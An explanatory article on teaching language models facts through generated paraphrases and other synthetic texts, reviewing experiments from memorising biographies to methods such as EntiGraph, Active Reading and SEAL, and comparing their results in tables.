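# Teaching language models with synthetic paraphrases, and how informative model-generated training text is

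## What does it mean to insert paraphrases of a document into a model's training data?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of what it can tell a user about the world comes from its training text. Developers sometimes want a model to answer questions about a particular document, such as a machine's repair manual or a scientific paper published last month. Training the model on the document alone often isn't enough. A common remedy is to have another language model paraphrase the document many times and to train on the paraphrases.

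The source document is the original text, and the generator is the model that rewrites it. A paraphrase is a rewrite that keeps the source's content and order and changes mainly the wording. A training insert is any text that someone adds to a model's training data to see or cause an effect. Natural text is text that people wrote for their own purposes.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

Imagine that the manual of a water pump, the Tarn 40, contains this sentence (neither the pump nor the manual exists):

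> The Tarn 40 pump shuts itself off when its bearing temperature reaches 83 °C.

Before a model can process the sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be common words, parts of rarer words, numbers or punctuation marks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons for working with parts of words. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, do not put spaces between words, and new words keep appearing however large a vocabulary gets.

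Training on the sentence is then a series of small guesses. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really comes next. Suppose the model has processed the sentence up to "reaches" and gives "83" a probability of 0.02. The loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. For a document of n tokens the losses add up to

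L(θ) = −[log P(t₁; θ) + log P(t₂ | t₁; θ) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁; θ)]

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens and θ stands for the model's weights, also called parameters: the many numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. An algorithm called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process moves on to more text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call this self-supervised learning, because the text supplies its own right answers and nobody has to label anything.

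The formula gives the loss on "83", the token that matters to a mechanic, the same weight as the loss on "its". The training step raises the probability of "83" after one particular sequence of words. It may not raise that probability after a question worded quite differently, and much of the research on paraphrases is about whether it does.

### Where inserts enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict tokens in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. After that, they use preference alignment to steer the model towards responses that people prefer.

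An experimenter can insert passages directly into pretraining. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* with OLMo, a model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions on the original data, but every 100 steps they replaced part of the batch (the group of texts the model processes between one weight update and the next) with their own passages. Each time the model sees a text that states a given fact counts as one exposure to that fact.

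Starting from a finished model takes less compute than training one from scratch. This approach, called continued pretraining, applies the same next-token training to new documents, as if they came at the end of the original data. The model may forget other things as it learns the new material, so developers mix in some ordinary training text to limit the forgetting, a practice known as replay.

"Finetuning" has more than one meaning. Jurafsky and Martin use it for any further training of a pretrained model on new data, including continued pretraining, but "supervised finetuning" is also another name for instruction tuning. In low-rank finetuning (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts a much smaller set of added weights. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, these added weights can run out of capacity when the dataset is very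 large.

### Knowledge in the weights and a document in the prompt

Someone with a question about the Tarn 40 could instead paste the manual into the prompt, the text the model receives as input. The model might well answer correctly, but it would not have lasting knowledge of the fact, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting changes the context and the activations, the temporary values the network computes while it processes an input.

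Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, call the two ways of storing the manual "activation memory" and "parametric memory". Activation memory holds the manual as vectors that the model computes from the prompt, while the weights stay unchanged. Parametric memory holds it as a change in the weights, and the model then answers the question with none of the manual in its prompt.

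Supplying knowledge in the context and storing it in the weights both have drawbacks. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, point out that a long context takes a lot of computation, that models use it unevenly, and that its contents disappear when the session ends. Knowledge in the weights survives the session, but nobody can read it there, cite it or move it to a different model, and it is hard to update without side effects. If the manufacturer lowers the shut-off point to 80 °C, someone can correct the manual in a minute, but a model that has learned 83 needs more training and may still give the old number afterward.

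### One fact, from manual to test

To get the shut-off temperature into the weights, a developer gives the manual to a generator and asks for rewrites. Three paraphrases of the sentence might read:

- Once the bearing in a Tarn 40 heats up to 83 °C, the pump switches off automatically.
- The Tarn 40 has an automatic cut-out that stops the pump at a bearing temperature of 83 °C.
- At 83 °C, measured at the bearing, the Tarn 40 stops on its own.

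These sentences train the model on different predictions, even though a human reader would find them interchangeable. When the pump's name comes before the number, the model has to predict "83" from the name, whereas in the sentence that opens with "At 83 °C", it has to predict the name from the number.

The developer can also ask for the same content in another form, such as a textbook chapter, a blog post or questions and answers. The term for this is an auxiliary view, which comes from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They treat paraphrasing as variation in the language of a single view. A passage for trainee mechanics would be an auxiliary view:

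> If a Tarn 40 stops mid-shift, the bearing temperature logged at that moment can be used to tell whether the pump shut itself off. It did if the temperature was 83 °C, but something else stopped it if the temperature was 60 °C.

A careful reader could work out everything in the mechanics' passage from the manual. But the passage uses the number and states an inference that the source sentence leaves implicit. A model that trains once on the source sentence, once on each paraphrase and once on the mechanics' passage has seen the fact five times.

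After training, the model is tested with questions such as "At what bearing temperature does the Tarn 40 pump shut itself off?" The manual is not in the prompt, so the model has to answer from its weights. The share of such questions it gets right is its closed-book accuracy. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that a question like "Where was he born?" makes sense only with the text at hand, so a closed-book question has to name its subject. If the test is multiple choice, the wrong options must look as plausible as the right one to a model that has never seen the fact. The questions must also stay out of the training data, or a high score may show only that the model has seen the test before.

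Researchers often also use a finer measure, the log probability a model assigns to the missing ending of a sentence. This detects small gains even when the model would still answer the question wrongly. Chang and colleagues wrote such tests at three levels of difficulty, which are easy to adapt to the pump example. The first repeats the source sentence up to "reaches" and leaves the model to supply the number. The second asks for the same number after a reworded sentence. The hardest requires the model to combine several sentences from the source. If the manual also says that an operator has to restart the pump by hand after an automatic shut-off, a tester could ask whether a Tarn 40 whose bearing reached 83 °C overnight, with nobody on site, was running in the morning.

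### Why people insert text

Experimenters use inserts as stand-ins for natural text to measure how much data a model needs to learn something. Ordinary training data makes this hard to measure because a well-known fact may appear on the web thousands of times, in uncounted forms, and the model may have been trained on it before the experiment began. Chang and colleagues inserted passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so they knew exactly when each model had been trained on a fact and in what words.

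The inserts can also imitate how facts are scattered across real text collections. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used a generator to expand invented facts into blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies. It produced 200 to 300 of these texts per entity in each language, averaging about 20 tokens each. Some state the fact outright and others only imply it.

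Developers have a more practical aim, which is to add to or change what a model knows. *SPA* (2026) describes one method, meant to produce a model that can answer questions about a small, specialised collection of documents without access to them. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers generate paraphrases because manuals and other niche texts seldom repeat a fact, but that doing so takes a lot of computation and typically a powerful model to generate them.

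Developers can also give a model access to a document through retrieval, where a search program finds the relevant passage and places it in the prompt, or by editing single facts directly in the weights. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, argues that retrieval keeps the knowledge outside the model and is limited by the size of the prompt, while editing does not scale from single facts to a whole collection. Developers could instead collect more natural text, but for a company's private documents there may be none. Some developers and researchers use generated documents to change what a model believes, as well as to add knowledge. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they train the model on documents that treat a chosen claim as true so that it comes to believe the claim.

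### How informative is a rewrite?

Both uses depend on how much a model learns from generated text. Informativeness is how much a given model learns about the content of interest per token of training text. It is measured per token because rewrites differ in length. The mechanics' passage is several times as long as the source sentence, so comparing one copy of each would favour the passage just because it gives the model more text to train on. In a token-matched comparison, the model trains on the same number of tokens about the subject in every condition. When one condition includes auxiliary views, Lee and colleagues match its token count by repeating the source document and its paraphrases more often in the other conditions.

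How informative a paraphrase is depends on whether it contains the document's facts, whether the model can extract them, and whether the model learns from it what it would have learned from the surrounding natural text.

Checking the content of a rewrite doesn't require training a model. A person or another model can compare the rewrite with the manual and look for "83 °C" and "bearing". Generators make mistakes. One might drop the word "bearing", leaving the reader to assume that the water is at 83 °C, or add a restart temperature that the manual never mentions. Yang, Band and colleagues worry that a generator will fabricate knowledge, so they give it the source documents every time it writes.

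How much a model extracts from a text depends on the model as much as on the text. A large model that has already processed thousands of pump manuals may need only a few exposures to learn the Tarn 40's shut-off temperature, while a small model needs many more. The only way to find out how many a particular model needs is to train it and test it.

It is harder to say what the surrounding text would have taught, because that text may not exist. Lee and colleagues give the example of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Besides rewording the paper, the tutorials, blog posts and forum answers that followed compared the design with older ones and answered questions the paper had left open. If the Tarn 40 were a real and popular pump, mechanics would have written about it too. They might have complained that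 the sensor reads high in summer, or recommended greasing the bearing before trying anything else. The manual contains none of this, so a faithful paraphrase of it cannot either.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A paraphrase can be accurate in every detail and still leave a particular model unable to produce the number when asked for it. If the generator writes 38 instead of 83, the model may learn 38 perfectly well, and its poor test score is then due to the generator's error rather than weak learning. Even a perfect score is little evidence about the missing context, because the test questions come from the same manual as the paraphrases, and a model could answer all of them but still be of little use to a mechanic.

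How much the gap between inserts and natural text matters depends on the purpose. A developer who only needs the model to give the right shut-off temperature can largely ignore what mechanics would have written, but an experimenter estimating how many natural mentions a model needs cannot. Suppose a model learns the temperature after 20 inserts. It might need more than 20 natural mentions, because a natural mention may be half a clause in a long thread about something else. It might need fewer if the thread explains why the bearing overheats and so makes the number easier to learn. Without knowing how the inserts compare with natural text, the experimenter cannot tell whether 20 is too high or too low.

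## Why does a model learn a fact better from several wordings than from repeated copies?

A model can lower its loss on the Tarn 40 manual by memorising the sentence that gives the shut-off temperature, but it may still be unable to use the fact elsewhere. Experiments with facts about invented people show how much memorising a text can differ from knowing its content.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. They used sentence templates to turn each person's details into a six-sentence biography, then trained a small model of 124 million parameters from scratch on only these biographies. To teach the model what a question looks like, they finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested it on questions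 about the other half.

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

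That figure, often cited as evidence for paraphrasing, combines the effects of new wording and new sentence order. In this experiment, changing the order helped more than changing the words. New wording with the sentences in their usual order raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%, while five shuffled versions of the same six sentences, with no new wording, gave 70%.

### How a fact becomes attached to a name

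To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. If a probe can read a person's employer from the activations just after the person's name, the model has already linked the two. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed at around 2% until the word directly before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was close to 100% before any of the six details had appeared.

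The fixed order explains the difference. In the single biographies, the employer was always the fifth fact after the name, so the model had already processed the name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. The last four together identify a person about as well as the name does. Training strengthens any association that helps predict the next token, so the model could learn, in effect, that whoever was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 and studied communications at MIT works for Meta. A question that supplies only the name provides none of those cues. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes directly after the name, and the model has to predict it from the name alone.

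Two other results fit this account. The model trained on single biographies did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name. Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence also helped, even with no other change. The probe could then read the employer early in the biography more than half the time.

A model that can say at what temperature the Tarn 40 shuts itself off may be unable to say which pump shuts itself off at 83 °C, a failure known as the reversal curse. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) gave models a detail about a person and asked for the person's name. Accuracy was virtually 0%, whatever the prompt. This makes sense because a sentence that names the pump first never trains the model to predict the name from the number. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*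 that training on reversed text removes the problem. A rewrite that opens with "At 83 °C" should have a similar effect for this one fact, so it is worth asking a generator to vary the order within sentences as well as the words.

Rewriting some facts can help a model learn others that have not been rewritten. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes showed that their details had become more closely tied to their names. Using general English text instead of the celebrity biographies did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrity biographies that the details in a biography belong to the name.

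### A less favourable result for paraphrases

Chang and colleagues inserted invented passages into OLMo's pretraining, a setup much closer to real pretraining than hundreds of passes over a set of biographies. For each passage, the model trained on either ten exact copies or ten different versions written by GPT-4.

Each exposure to an exact copy raised the log probability of the right answer more than a paraphrase did on all three levels of Chang and colleagues' test, including the one that used reworded sentences. But the model forgot exact copies faster. After the last exposure, the gain shrank roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For a half-trained model with seven billion parameters, each tenfold increase in steps removed about 25% of the gain on verbatim sentences after exact copies, and about 21% after paraphrases. By step 2,000, the two methods had reached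 a similar level. In a more fully trained version of the model, however, the gain on questions that combine several sentences faded slightly faster after paraphrases.

Lee and colleagues describe this result as degraded factual learning from paraphrases. That is true of the gain at each exposure but overstates the difference in the final outcome, which was closer to a tie. The copies and the paraphrases also covered different sets of 40 passages, so the comparison was not exact. The passages themselves may have favoured copying, because Chang and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin and end every sentence with a named entity and to avoid pronouns. Even the exact copies therefore had something like the repeated full names that helped in the biography experiment.

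### Batch size and overfitting

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed that batch size explains the disagreement. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 texts with 512 tokens each, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 texts with 2,048 tokens each.

Lee and colleagues used more complicated material than biographies. They collected 36 documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. To check that the OLMo-2 models had not seen the documents, they searched the pretraining data for each title and ten sentences from each text, and found no matches. They then continued pretraining models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps. Every batch mixed material from the documents with general text. In one condition the document material was always the original text, and in another it cycled through the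 original and nine paraphrases. Further conditions added auxiliary views, which helped more than paraphrases did. The tests had 6,435 factual items, each based on a single sentence of a document, and 430 inference items, whose answers the documents imply but do not state.

The batch-size comparison used six of the documents. With 64 texts per batch, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on the inference items for about 20 exposures to exact copies, then its performance levelled off and dropped sharply. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. With 256 texts per batch, the drop largely disappeared, and exact copies worked nearly as well as paraphrases.

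On the factual items, models with at least 7 billion parameters did better with paraphrases than with copies at small batch sizes. At a batch size of 256, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did worse with paraphrases. Paraphrasing was slightly harmful for the smallest model. Lee and colleagues also resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 1,024, this time with the full set of conditions. The differences between paraphrases and copies were then too small to matter. The model answered 37.5% of factual multiple-choice questions correctly after paraphrases and 37.2% after copies. On inference questions, it scored 41.7% after paraphrases and 42.1% after copies.

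Batch size matters because each training step lowers the average loss over the whole batch. If one text in every batch is the Tarn 40 manual, it accounts for about 1.6% of the average in a batch of 64 and about 0.1% in a batch of 1,024. The other texts counteract any change that makes ordinary language harder to predict. A small batch has fewer of them, so repeated copies can make the model overfit, which means fitting the peculiarities of the training text at the expense of what would carry over to other text. A large batch limits this overfitting, much as a large amount of replay does, so paraphrases help less.

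This explanation fits the inference items well but is less convincing for the reversal on the factual items. Lee and colleagues attribute that reversal to general text diluting the training signal from the paraphrases, but the same amount of general text also dilutes the signal from exact copies. Perhaps exact copies are less affected because successive copies push the weights in nearly the same direction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

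Chang and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a batch size of 128, and the results fit the explanation only partly. The gains built up in much the same way as before, but the model now forgot copies and paraphrases at almost the same rate. If a small batch were enough to give paraphrases an advantage, that advantage should have appeared here. It probably also requires more repetition. Their model saw each passage only ten times over a thousand steps, whereas the copies in the later experiment came at every step and did no harm until about the twentieth.

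So paraphrases seem to matter most when batches are small and repetitions are many and closely spaced. The biography experiment was an extreme case of both, with no general text in the training data. A company that trains a model for many passes over a few private manuals is probably in a similar position, but a developer who adds the same manuals to a full pretraining run is not. The figures of 20 and 40 exposures come from one model size, one batch size and six documents, so they will not hold everywhere.

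### Stating a fact and using it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied batches of a single training example. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

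Each answer received two grades. An answer passed the lenient grade if it stated the relevant fact, but passed the strict grade only if it reached the right conclusion. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that replies only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient grade but fails the strict one, because it hasn't said that the vessel would melt.

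Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Training longer on the repeated statements did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact.

The difference was larger when the models had to learn one fact after another. After twenty facts, a model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, compared with 46% for a model trained on varied examples. In a follow-up experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and changed the format of the first fact and the later ones separately. The format of the first fact made no clear difference. The model answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts came as varied examples, but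 only 8% to 9% when they came as repeated statements. Repetition therefore mainly damages what the model already knows, as one would expect if it causes overfitting.

Even then, the model does not always lose the fact completely. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Learning that fact had raised the log probability of a sentence stating it, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained.

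Some of the 24 varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, so they differed in more than wording. O'Neill and colleagues therefore tried a set with only recall and paraphrase prompts. The gap between lenient and strict scores still shrank, from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the model did not need worked applications to get better at using the fact. But because these examples were prompts with answers, they gave the model both practice in responding to requests and varied wordings, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

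### Retrieving a fact through an unfamiliar request

Jang and colleagues separated learning a fact from learning to respond to requests for it. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages, using invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B". The other trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions with answers and lines such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies received identical training on statements giving 1,000 new capitals. The table shows the share of these new capitals that each copy then produced correctly for each form of request. Only the form in the first row had appeared in either stage.

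| Request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

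Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, but replacing "is" with a colon was enough to make the first copy fail. Its score on the last request stayed at zero even with four times as much training in the second stage. The text just before the answer matters most. In a version of the experiment with five types of fact, ending the list request with "is" rather than a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%.

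The model had the capitals in its weights but failed to retrieve them. Jang and colleagues took the activations from just before the answer in a successful request and substituted them into the failing list request, which raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%.

Paraphrases that were themselves statements did almost nothing to fix this. Jang and colleagues compared small amounts of each kind of text, and measured accuracy on the list request for facts that had appeared only as statements. At an exposure level of 5%, accuracy was 0.3% with declarative paraphrases and 38.1% with examples in request form. The request-form examples do not have to be true. When the first stage matched every country with another country's capital, average accuracy on the two requests that most clearly separated the copies ("The capital of X:" and the list form) was 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after statements alone.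 It was 94.4% when the first stage was about currencies.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect when they mixed questions and answers about half of the people in their biographies into pretraining. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography in one wording. The same kind of questions were nearly useless when they came after pretraining. The model therefore seems to need practice answering questions before or while it learns the facts.

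So fifty rewordings of the pump manual's shut-off sentence could still leave a model unable to fill in a form with the entry "Shut-off temperature:". A few such entries about other pumps might fix this. How far this holds for large models is uncertain, because most of the detailed results come from a model with 410 million parameters and from facts that fit on one line. The central contrast also appeared in other model families, but only in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

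### Can noise replace paraphrases?

If paraphrases help mainly by preventing overfitting, a simpler method that takes much less compute might have the same effect. Pulivarthi and colleagues tested one such method, KItCAT, which replaces a random selection of the input tokens each time the model goes through the text. The pump sentence might become "The Tarn 40 pump shuts ladder off when its violin temperature reaches", and the model still has to predict "83". Another variant replaces the selected tokens with a blank marker. Because the replacements fall in different places on every pass, the model hardly ever trains on exactly the same input twice and cannot rely on one exact sequence of words.

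Averaged over four collections of documents, random replacement raised the accuracy of a Mistral model with seven billion parameters from 17.6% to 27.7%. The best results came from corrupting about 15% to 30% of the tokens. On a collection about invented companies, Pulivarthi and colleagues also compared the method directly with generated text:

| Training text | Accuracy without corruption | Accuracy with corruption |
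|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 13.6% | 27.6% |
| With tenfold rephrasing | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| With generated text about how the entities in the documents relate | 36.1% | 53.1% |

Corruption alone did as well as tenfold rephrasing and used about 15% as much computation. It provides regularisation, which means it discourages the model from overfitting, but it adds no information and no new way of expressing a fact. This suggests that regularisation alone can produce as large a gain as paraphrases do.

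Paraphrases may do more than regularise training. If corruption and paraphrasing had the same effect, combining them should add little, but together they reached 43.4%, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains would give. Replacing half of the tokens lowered accuracy on the company documents, which suggests that the combined gain did not come simply from stronger regularisation. Pulivarthi and colleagues conclude that corruption does not fully replace paraphrases. The benefit of the two simple variants also depends on the model. For Qwen3-14B, the better one raised average accuracy only from 17.8% to 19.9%.

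*Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise inside the model instead. Its method, LaPael, trains small networks to disturb the activations in the model's early layers roughly as rewording a sentence would. These networks learn from paraphrases of other sentences, so the new documents need no paraphrasing. In a test based on SQuAD, a standard set of questions, ordinary finetuning scored 76.1 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Adding paraphrases raised the score to 80.5, and LaPael reached 84.5 without paraphrases of the test's documents. Those documents were single sentences written to contain the answers. With the original, messier passages, LaPael scored only 34.7, against 29.7 for ordinary finetuning.

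Kang and colleagues also tried random noise that was not trained on paraphrases. With it, the model scored 89.5 on another set of questions, StreamingQA, compared with 91.9 with the learned noise. They report a score for ordinary finetuning of 88.3 in one table and 81.2 in another, so plain noise accounts for either about a third of the improvement or more than three quarters. Adding real paraphrases improved LaPael's results further, as it did for token corruption.

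Neither kind of noise changes the order of a text. It cannot put the temperature before the pump's name or turn a statement into a request, so it is not an obvious remedy for the reversal curse or the failures with colons. In the biography experiment, adding ordinary English to the training data as regularisation did not help either, and the model still could not answer questions about people with a single biography.

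## How are generated texts made from a document, and which kinds teach it best?

A generator can turn a statement into a question or bring together two facts that are forty pages apart in the source, which random noise cannot do. Whether it does so depends mostly on its instructions. Researchers have tried methods ranging from a single rephrasing prompt to a generator that learns from the test scores of the model trained on its text.

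### How the methods work

The simplest method is to request the same kind of rewrite many times. The generator picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different text each time. Yang and colleagues used three fixed prompts, for easy, medium and hard versions of a text. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used similar prompts and describe the easy style as suitable for a toddler, the medium style as similar to Wikipedia, and the hard style as terse and abstruse.

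In question-and-answer generation, the generator writes questions whose answers are in a document. Lin, Berges and colleagues told it to list all such questions, one per line, with the shortest possible answers (*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, 2025). A line for the pump manual might read "At what bearing temperature does the Tarn 40 shut itself off? 83 °C."

In EntiGraph, the method of Yang and colleagues, the generator first lists the important entities in a document, which can be people, places, objects or concepts. It then receives the document again with two or three of these entities and writes about how they are related. The generator repeats this second step for every pair and every triple, so the number of texts grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 30 entities give 435 pairs and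 4,060 triples.

Suppose the pump manual gives the shut-off temperature on page 3 and the operator's duties on page 43. A text about "bearing temperature" and "operator" would probably explain that once the bearing reaches 83 °C, the pump stays off until an operator restarts it by hand. A paraphrase keeps the order of the source, so it would leave these facts forty pages apart.

Active Reading, the method of Lin and colleagues, lets the generator choose the format. The generator first proposes study strategies that suit the document, such as a timeline for a historical text, and then applies each one separately. In a second version, aimed at a particular test, the prompt mentions a trivia competition. The generator writes questions that cover everything in the document, and then a strategy for memorising each kind of information.

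SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, goes further and trains the generator. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model that is to learn the facts also writes the text. One round works as follows:

1. The model receives a short passage and writes five sets of implications, which are statements that follow from the passage or restate it.
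2. For each set, a separate copy of the model trains on that set, using low-rank finetuning.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without having it in the prompt.
4. The set whose copy improved most gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. The original model trains on the winning sets, which makes it more likely to write similar text.

For N passages with M sets each, the gradient of the loss in the last step is approximately

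−(1/NM) Σ rᵢⱼ ∇ log P(setᵢⱼ | passageᵢ; θ)

where rᵢⱼ is the reward for set j on passage i. Sets with a reward of 0 drop out of the sum, so the update is just ordinary finetuning on the winners. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with 50 passages each. Every set takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, and every passage used to train the generator needs its own questions and answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a variant in which the model also writes its own instructions, instead of always receiving the one about implications.

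*SPA* returns to fixed prompts but uses seven. The generator explains the key concepts of a text, arranges them in a mind map, draws out implications, writes questions and answers that take some critical thought, invents a case study, writes a discussion between two readers, and explains the text as a teacher would. Each prompt produces a seventh of the tokens, and each includes an instruction to keep strictly to the source.

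### What a generator can add beyond new wording

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens each and totaled 1.3 million. EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to expand them to 455 million tokens. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B (eight billion parameters) on two passes through this text, with some replay. The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and every question named its article and author.

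Closed-book accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, compared with 51.30% for GPT-4, which had no special training on the articles. The gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling of the text added about as much as the one before. A mathematical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to the curve predicts that accuracy will eventually level off.

Training on the articles themselves did worse than no training at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow sample of English may damage the model's general ability. They also suggest that the articles express each piece of knowledge in too few ways, which leads to problems such as the reversal curse. Other experiments, however, found small gains from raw text. Rephrasing the articles helped, but the gains grew so much more slowly than with EntiGraph that Yang and colleagues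 stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

When a search program supplied relevant extracts, the model scored 60.35% without any training on the articles and 62.60% after EntiGraph training. A developer who can search the documents for every question therefore gains only about two points from training on 455 million tokens of text.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with harder questions and far more text. Their SimpleWikiQA test has 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial filings. They generated between 3.5 and 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set for the same number of steps.

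| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, questions that ask for a stated fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42% | 3.93% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 18.43% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 43.87% |
| Questions and answers | 47.87% | 44.23% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33% | 66.18% |
| Active Reading, aimed at a trivia test | 66.25% | 61.49% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.85% | 84.71% |

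Paraphrases stopped helping early. Questions and answers did well at first and then levelled off, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading matched the score the untrained model got with the document in its prompt. That is a modest standard, because the untrained model was not very good at using the document. A larger, instruction-tuned Llama model, also given the document, answered 90.55% of the same questions correctly.

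Lin and colleagues suspect that Active Reading does better than the other methods because its texts differ more from one another in their wording. This is a correlation, and they did not vary diversity on its own. Leaving out facts does not seem to explain why the other methods do worse. When a model judged whether the generated texts contained the answers to 100 questions, about 75 texts from any method covered nearly all of them, and question-and-answer text covered the most.

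When they made the collection of articles 16 times larger, still under 2% of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. A much higher learning rate (the size of each weight change) and a lot more replay restored it. With these settings, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens generated from all six million articles and an equal amount of ordinary text. It scored 23.5% on the full set of obscure questions, up from 7.3% before training and close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But its score on a school mathematics test fell from 54.4% to 48.6%, and its score on a programming test fell from 48.0% to 39.4%.

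### When the generator learns to repeat itself

SEAL did well in its original test, which used the model Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD. Zweiger and colleagues tried it on one passage at a time and on 200 passages together, with five generated texts per passage in the larger test.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
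| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of reinforcement learning, a small model wrote better training text for itself than GPT-4.1 wrote for it. Further rounds added little. When the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

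*SPA* later used the same 200-passage setting with much more text, generating up to 3,200 texts per passage, or 120 million tokens in all, with the same number of tokens for every method. It also compared methods on the QuALITY articles and on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions require facts from several news articles.

| Method | SQuAD, 120M tokens | QuALITY, 455M tokens | MultiHop-RAG, 15M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
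| No training | 31.31% | 39.27% | 60.91% |
| Rephrasing | 86.86% | not tested | not tested |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% | 52.33% | not tested |
| SEAL | 74.23% | not tested | not tested |
| EntiGraph | not tested | 56.22% | 85.42% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% | 83.33% |
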